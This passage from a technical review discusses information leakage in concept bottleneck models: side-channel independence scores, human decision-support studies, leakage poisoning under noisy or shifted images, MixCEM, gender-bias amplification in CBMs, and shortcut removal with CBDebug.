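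Comparing the sizes of weights is also misleading when the values they multiply have different scales. A concept value lies between 0 and 1, while the extra activations have no fixed limits. An activation of 40 with a weight of 0.1 contributes 4 points, twice as much as a concept value of 1 with a weight of 2.

A better test would add up everything the extra activations contribute to each species' score and measure how much the total varies between photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga does not report it.

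### Switching off the side channel

Debot and Marra measured total reliance on the side channel in other models. For each input, they compared the model's normal prediction with the one it made after they replaced the side channel's output with a value that does not depend on the input. Their sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two predictions are the same.

In the two-coin example, suppose the concept value is exactly c1 and a residual holds c2. Fixing the residual at 0 changes the model's output from c1 OR c2 to c1. The prediction differs only when c1 is 0 and c2 is 1, so the SIS is 75%.

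Debot and Marra tested five designs, including CEMs and a model similar to a hybrid CBM. They used CelebA, with labels such as "young", and MNIST-Addition, in which the model sees two handwritten digits and predicts their sum. They rounded the concept predictions to yes or no to prevent leakage through concept probabilities.

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on MNIST-Addition, where the concepts identify both digits and therefore determine the sum. Scores were low there even when the label predictor was flexible enough to calculate the sum. Models may therefore use a side channel for more than filling gaps in the concept set, the purpose Espinosa Zarlenga proposes for it.

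Some of these scores may be too low, however. For models whose side channel is a vector, Debot and Marra replaced the vector with its average over the training data. The label predictor may never have received anything like this average during training, so some predictions may have changed because the input was unfamiliar. The scores are also less precise than the paper suggests. Its own formula gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, not 2, for a score of 60% on 1,000 test inputs at 95% confidence.

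To reduce reliance on the side channel, Debot and Marra added a penalty to the training loss that grows as the two predictions move apart. They compared linear models trained on CelebA with and without the penalty. Accuracy was 84.75% with it and 84.94% without. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed activations. With it, the largest weights belonged to concepts such as gray hair, and concepts made up a much larger share of the total weight. The penalty also made models respond better to corrections.

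In this case, the model could rely much less on unnamed information with almost no loss of accuracy. The loss would probably be much larger on CUB with 22 concepts. If the hybrid model without its residual were no more accurate than the independent CBM, removing the residual would change at least 25.7% of its predictions, so its SIS could not exceed about 74%.

The penalty can also reduce accuracy if the label predictor is too simple. On MNIST-Addition, the accurate linear models depended completely on the side channel, and those that were independent of it were very inaccurate. Using a label predictor that is easy to interpret may therefore make a model rely more on uninterpretable information from the side channel.

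The SIS differs from the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues, which estimates the share of the available label information that the concepts hold. Debot and Marra give the example of a linear model whose only nonzero weight is on an unnamed activation. If that activation only repeats information from the concepts, the completeness score is 100%, even though changing a concept has no effect on the prediction. The SIS would be low, because without the side channel the model gives every input the same label. However, the SIS counts only changes of label, so it is unaffected if the side channel raises the model's confidence in a label from 55% to 95%.

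### What a model without leakage fails to explain

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, models without leakage can't fully explain their predictions either. This confuses the true label with the model's prediction. Even when concepts are missing, a hard CBM's displayed concepts fully determine its prediction. The two-coin example shows the difference. The true label is c1 OR c2, and both models below display only c1.

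| | Uses only c1 | Also uses a hidden c2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 75% | 100% |
| Uncertainty about the prediction, given c1 | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Uncertainty about the true label, given c1 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Uncertainty about the true label, given c1 and the prediction | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |

Espinosa Zarlenga is right that the concept gives a user equally little information about the true label in both models. But a user who knows the first model's rule can work out every prediction from the displayed concept, while a user of the second model has to guess whenever c1 is false. The second model's prediction does, however, contain information about the true label that the concept does not.

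The first model's advantage covers only the step from concepts to label. Its encoder may still be an opaque network that infers a concept from the wrong part of the image. The independent CBM in Espinosa Zarlenga's comparison isn't quite a hard CBM, because its label predictor receives probabilities. Two birds with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 for "large" could get different predictions, and a user who sees only "large: yes" for both would not know why.

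### How useful a partial explanation is

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, since experts often explain their own reasoning only partly. The 2026 paper also draws a comparison with mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of trained networks. Researchers in that field use sparse autoencoders to break down a language model's activations into features that people can often name, and they change some of those features to steer the model's output. They treat information outside the named features as unavoidable. The comparison supports using a partly understood model when the aim is to control it, but it is weaker support for treating a concept list as an explanation. Successful steering shows that a feature can affect the output, but not that the named features account for a particular output.

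The value of a partial explanation depends on whether users know how much it leaves out. If a model displays "bone spurs" and predicts severe arthritis, the bone spurs may be real but not the reason for the grade. Users cannot tell this from the concept list alone, but a second prediction with the side channel switched off, as in the cancer example, would show whether the grade depends on that channel.

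### Experiments with people

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of whether concepts help people make better decisions. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items with one of four levels of support. The model displayed six concepts and was right on eight of each person's ten items.

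| Support | Correct, emails | Correct, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw concepts were significantly more accurate than people without support. But they were only 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than people who saw just the label, and these differences were not significant. They were also only 2 or 3 points more accurate than the model alone, which was right on 80% of the items by design.

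When the model misclassified an email, people who saw concepts they could not change got the answer right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. This is the best evidence that concepts help people catch errors, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the sparrow study found no significant difference of this kind.

When people could change concept values, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones for sparrows, and 22% and 9% for emails. They left most wrong values uncorrected, and about a third of participants never changed anything. An intervention curve that ends with every concept corrected may therefore describe a situation that rarely occurs in practice.

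For sparrows, people were right 88% of the time on items where they changed a concept and 79% on the others. For emails, changing concepts made no significant difference. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to identify and people interact with the model. The people who interacted may also have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the sparrow result, because excluding people who never changed a concept did not improve accuracy in the email study.

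Each study used a single, independently trained CBM, so neither shows whether leakage reduces these benefits. It might, because the extra activations in a hybrid CBM can cause a wrong prediction even when every displayed concept is correct, and a user who checks the concepts would find nothing wrong.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) shows that people also change concepts for reasons other than correcting errors. In its study of experts, only about half of the interventions were corrections. In its study of lay people, those with an accurate model mostly adjusted concepts that were already correct, apparently to learn how the model worked. The lay study had only 13 participants per condition. This appears to be the work that Bogani and colleagues attribute to Furby and colleagues, in which lay people played Blackjack and experts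 classified skin images.

Leakage could mislead people who explore a model in this way. Suppose a user sets "large" to "no" for a raven to see whether size matters. In a hybrid CBM, the extra activations still describe the original photograph, so the model may keep predicting "raven" even if size matters for other birds. L_int does not prepare the label predictor for such a change, because it uses only true concept values.

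Other studies with people test different parts of the explanation:

- In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), participants looked for concepts in a photograph and guessed the model's output, using explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts.
- In a study by Das and colleagues (2023), which Bogani and colleagues describe, concept explanations helped people improve at two game-like tasks. There were 15 participants per condition, and they could not change the concepts.
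- In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people each answered 18 questions, which included finding the image that did not fit a concept and naming the concept that a set of images shared.
- In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), people chose phrases to describe the image regions that a model associated with each concept. There were 20 participants per concept for handwritten digits and 30 for bird photographs.

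None of these studies appears to vary the amount of leakage. When people can name a concept, this shows that they understand it, but not that the model's prediction depends on it. Asking people to guess the model's output is a more direct test of whether the explanation describes the model's reasoning, because information that the model uses but does not display should make its output harder to guess.

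Espinosa Zarlenga cites two user studies on accuracy, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in artificial intelligence* and *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019). As their titles indicate, the studies concern attitudes and trust, which can differ from how well people perform with a model. In the sparrow study, people who changed at least one concept were more accurate than those who saw only the label (86% against 79%), but they rated the model lower on whether it could outperform a human novice.

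A direct test of whether leakage makes explanations less useful would give people two models that have the same concepts and similar accuracy but rely to different degrees on information the concepts don't name. Debot and Marra's two linear CelebA models, whose accuracies differ by only 0.19 percentage points, nearly meet these conditions.

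## Tests under distribution shift, bias and shortcuts

Most of the results so far come from test data that closely resemble the training data. In practice the data can change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. This change, called a distribution shift, can make leaked information misleading.

The TravelingBirds dataset, a version of CUB made by Koh and colleagues, gives each species one kind of background in the training photographs and another in the test photographs. Yellow-headed blackbirds, for example, appear on aircraft carriers in training and in saunas in testing. A residual can store "aircraft carrier" as easily as an unannotated eye-ring, because both help to predict the species in training. In the test photographs, the background becomes evidence for the wrong species, and correcting the named concepts does not remove that evidence.

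### Leakage poisoning

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, studied how distribution shifts affect interventions, and believe they were the first to do so. The lead author defended leakage a year later. They trained models on ordinary images and tested them on images with "salt and pepper" noise, which sets randomly chosen color values to their minimum or maximum. In the main tests, the noise changed at most 10% of the values in an image.

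The table shows species accuracy on CUB with all 112 concepts. The residual version of the post-hoc CBM also passes on information from outside its concepts.

| Model | Clean, no corrections | Noisy, no corrections | Clean, all concepts corrected | Noisy, all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint soft CBM | 71.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0% | 3.8% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
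| Post-hoc CBM with residual | 71.8% | 4.3% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

Without corrections, the noise ruined the predictions of all three models. Once someone had corrected every concept, the soft CBM did equally well on clean and noisy photographs, because its label predictor no longer received anything computed from the photograph.

The two post-hoc models differ mainly in the residual. After a full correction, the residual raises accuracy by about 5 percentage points on clean photographs but lowers it by about 33 on noisy ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this drop leakage poisoning. It is far larger than the variation between training runs, which was several points. Corrections still helped the residual model, but they could not remove the misleading information in the residual.

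CEMs have the same problem, because a correction selects a vector that the encoder computed from the noisy image. Clean and noisy images formed separate groups in two-dimensional maps of the CEM's representations, even after every correction. Such maps can distort distances, so the accuracy figures are better evidence.

The joint soft CBM also leaks, but correcting all of its concepts removes the leakage. Leakage that remains after such a correction helps on clean data with missing concepts but can do harm on noisy data.

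The paper proposes a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After someone corrects a set of concepts, a model's accuracy on any test data should be at least as high as the accuracy on ordinary data of the best classifier that receives only those corrected values. A model below this standard would be more accurate if it ignored the photograph and used only the corrected concepts. The researchers estimated the standard with a network trained on true concepts, hiding each concept with a probability of 25%. On tasks with many concepts, the training almost never included cases with only a few known concepts, so the estimate may be too low for the first few corrections.

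### How MixCEM limits leaked information

To reduce leakage poisoning, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM). It keeps the CEM's two vectors per concept, but makes each the sum of a global part, which is the same for every image, and a residual part computed from the image. For the "present" vector,

cᵢ⁺ = c̄ᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) rᵢ⁺(x)

Here c̄ᵢ⁺ is the global part, rᵢ⁺(x) is the residual part, and H(p̂ᵢ) is the entropy of the predicted concept probability in bits. If the model gives "large" a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.08 and 92% of the residual part gets through. At a probability of 0.6, the entropy is 0.97 and 3% gets through. Less of the residual part tends to get through for unfamiliar images, because the encoder tends to be less certain about the concepts in them. After training, the researchers use separate data to adjust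 the probabilities so that they better reflect the model's uncertainty.

The training objective also includes the label loss computed with the true concepts and only the global parts of the vectors. This term is close to L_int, but L_int keeps the residual. Training also removes some residual parts at random so that the label predictor learns to work without them.

On clean photographs from CUB with 22 concepts, MixCEM was as accurate as a CEM (74.5% and 74.4%), while a joint soft CBM reached 56.5%. With 5% noise and no corrections, MixCEM identified 29.7% of the birds and the CEM 24.1%, and the gap was larger after corrections. On noisy images from AwA2 with nine concepts, the paper reports that MixCEM improved on CEMs by up to about 48%.

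The researchers also blurred, rotated, rescaled and downsampled the images. When they reduced images to a quarter of their size and corrected every concept, MixCEM was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than a CEM. In another test, they trained models on handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers. MixCEM again did better than a CEM, but the CEM had been hard to train on that task.

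MixCEM usually met the minimum standard but fell short on CIFAR-10 and on a small part of the CelebA curve. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that unreliable concept labels caused this. They also acknowledge that MixCEM does not always recover its clean accuracy when concepts are missing, and that it may fail if a shift makes a concept unrecognizable to the expert as well.

The gate may be less useful against shortcuts than against noise. Noise makes most concepts harder to recognize, but a changed background, such as a sauna, need not make a bird's beak harder to see. If the encoder stays confident, the gate stays open. MixCEM was still the most accurate model on TravelingBirds with 22 concepts, both with and without corrections. The researchers credit the global vectors, which force the model to use the same representation of a concept whatever the background. With all 112 concepts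 and no corrections, however, soft CBMs, ProbCBMs and hybrid CBMs were more accurate than MixCEM on the changed backgrounds. Hybrid CBMs have a residual, so leaky models are not always the least accurate when the background changes.

### Gender bias in photographs of activities

A model can also rely on unwanted cues when the test data resemble the training data. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a concept bottleneck reduces gender bias. In theory it should, because concepts such as "a stove" leave out faces and other details that reveal gender.

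The study used 20,792 photographs from ImSitu, a dataset of people doing things such as frying or pedaling, with 200 activities as labels. Men appear in 51.9% of the photographs, but most activities are less balanced. On average, the more common gender in an activity accounts for 61.5% of its photographs. The CBMs were label-free, with concept scores from CLIP.

The measure of bias comes from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018). The paper uses "model leakage" to mean how well someone could guess a person's gender from the activity the model predicts, not information leakage in concept values. Some model leakage is unavoidable because the activities themselves are unbalanced by gender. The researchers therefore randomly change true labels until they are as inaccurate as the model's predictions, then measure how well someone could guess gender from those labels. Bias amplification is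 model leakage minus this baseline. If someone could guess gender correctly 67% of the time from the model's predictions and 59% of the time from the changed labels, bias amplification is 8 percentage points.

Tong and colleagues compared CBMs with an opaque classifier trained directly on CLIP's image features. They also tested adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to infer gender from the model's output and trains the model to prevent it.

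| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification | Bias amplification after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 30.74% | 7.12% | not tested |
| Opaque classifier | 44.10% | 8.68% | 7.21% |
| CBM with few nonzero weights | 41.51% | 8.19% | 6.87% |
| CBM with top-k filter | 43.35% | 7.84% | 6.29% |

The ordinary CBM reduced bias amplification by only 0.49 points compared with the opaque classifier. Tong and colleagues suspect leakage is the reason, since most of the concepts have nothing to do with gender. For one photograph of frying, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. The concepts that contributed most, such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", made sense, but using only the top 25 changed the prediction to "cooking". The other 307 together contributed about as much as the top eight.

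The top-k filter is meant to reduce leakage by keeping only the k highest concept scores for each photograph and setting the others to zero. It lowered bias amplification by another 0.35 points. But the filtered CBM was also more accurate than the ordinary one, so it's unclear whether the filter reduced total leakage. The study infers leakage from these patterns rather than measuring it with a score such as CTL.

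Combining the filter with adversarial debiasing gave the lowest bias amplification, 28% below the opaque classifier's. However, debiasing the opaque classifier alone reduced amplification by 17%, so more than half of the improvement did not require concepts.

Removing concepts was less successful. When Tong and colleagues removed the concepts most closely associated with gender and retrained the CBM, bias did not fall. They think the new model inferred gender from other concepts. Setting the unwanted concepts to zero without retraining lowered bias amplification by 0.3 to 0.5 points, but also lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

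### Removing a shortcut and retraining

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, found a similar problem with shortcuts and developed a retraining method to address it. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, waterbirds appear mostly on water backgrounds and landbirds mostly on land backgrounds. A model that relies on the background does well on average but poorly on unusual combinations, such as a waterbird in a forest. The usual measure is therefore worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

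A user first looks through the model's concepts and marks the unwanted ones, such as "beach" or "forest". The method, CBDebug, then uses the marked concepts in three steps:

1. It scores every training photograph for the unwanted concepts.
2. It shuffles the labels to create a comparison set in which backgrounds and species are unrelated, and trains a classifier to tell real pairs of scores and labels from shuffled ones. If η is the probability that a pair is shuffled, the photograph gets a weight of η/(1 − η). A waterbird in a forest looks like a shuffled pair, so it might have an η of 0.8 and a weight of 4. A waterbird at sea might have an η of 0.2 and a weight of 0.25.
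3. It adds images of unwanted concepts to photographs with low weights, for example bamboo to a picture of a waterbird at sea, and keeps the label.

The model then retrains on the weighted and altered photographs. Six people tested the method on two kinds of CBM. PIP-Net uses patches of training images as concepts, and the post-hoc CBM uses concepts described in words. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

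| | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Unwanted concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Removing concepts made the post-hoc CBM worse, perhaps because it had relied so heavily on the background that it made little use of the birds. After ordinary retraining, new background concepts such as "bamboo" became important. CBDebug did better, but its result for the post-hoc CBM had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

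The method works only if users can find the shortcut in the list of concepts. If a hybrid CBM stores the background in its extra, unnamed activations, users have no concept to mark.

### Whether shortcuts count against leakage

Researchers have linked leakage to security weaknesses, and Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that it may also make interventions fail under distribution shifts and encourage shortcuts, which can lead to unfair models or violate privacy. But he argues that shortcuts are a general problem of neural networks, and that blaming leakage obscures their origin and separates the problem from existing research on robustness. However, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which he co-wrote, states that leakage can itself be seen as a form of shortcut learning, because the model uses a concept differently from a human expert.

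Critics can reply that people choose a concept-based model because they expect it to expose such shortcuts. Enouen and Galhotra come close to this argument. They accept that CBMs learn shortcuts too, but value models that represent shortcuts as explicit concepts, so that users can find and remove them.

Espinosa Zarlenga is right that removing leakage would not remove shortcuts. An encoder without leakage can still infer wing color from the background, but the shortcut then shows up as a wrong wing color, which a user can notice and correct. When the background affects the label through a residual, the user sees no such sign. Shortcuts occur in all neural networks, but that does not answer this objection, because nobody expects an opaque network to reveal them. It also does not explain leakage poisoning, which concerns corrections that an ordinary opaque network does not allow.

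Researchers could measure how much leakage contributes by training a leaky model, a non-leaky model and an opaque network on the same data with a known shortcut, then testing all three on the same shifted data. The models should share an image encoder, and the concept set should be incomplete, since that is where leakage is supposed to be necessary. If all three lost about the same amount of accuracy, Espinosa Zarlenga's view would gain support. If the non-leaky model lost much less than the other two, leakage would be an important way that models pick up the shortcut. To test the critics' point, researchers would also need to ask users whether they can detect the shortcut from each model's explanation.

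None of the three main studies above makes the full comparison. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested many leaky models and several kinds of CBM, including independent ones, on shifted data, but their tables give the opaque network's accuracy only on unshifted data. Tong and colleagues included an opaque classifier but did not shift the data or include a model known to be leakage-free. Enouen and Galhotra used data with known shortcuts, but their main experiments compare ways of retraining CBMs. Koh and colleagues (2020) came closer. They found that both joint and independent CBMs made fewer errors on TravelingBirds than a standard network, but they used the complete set of 112 concepts, which makes leakage less likely.
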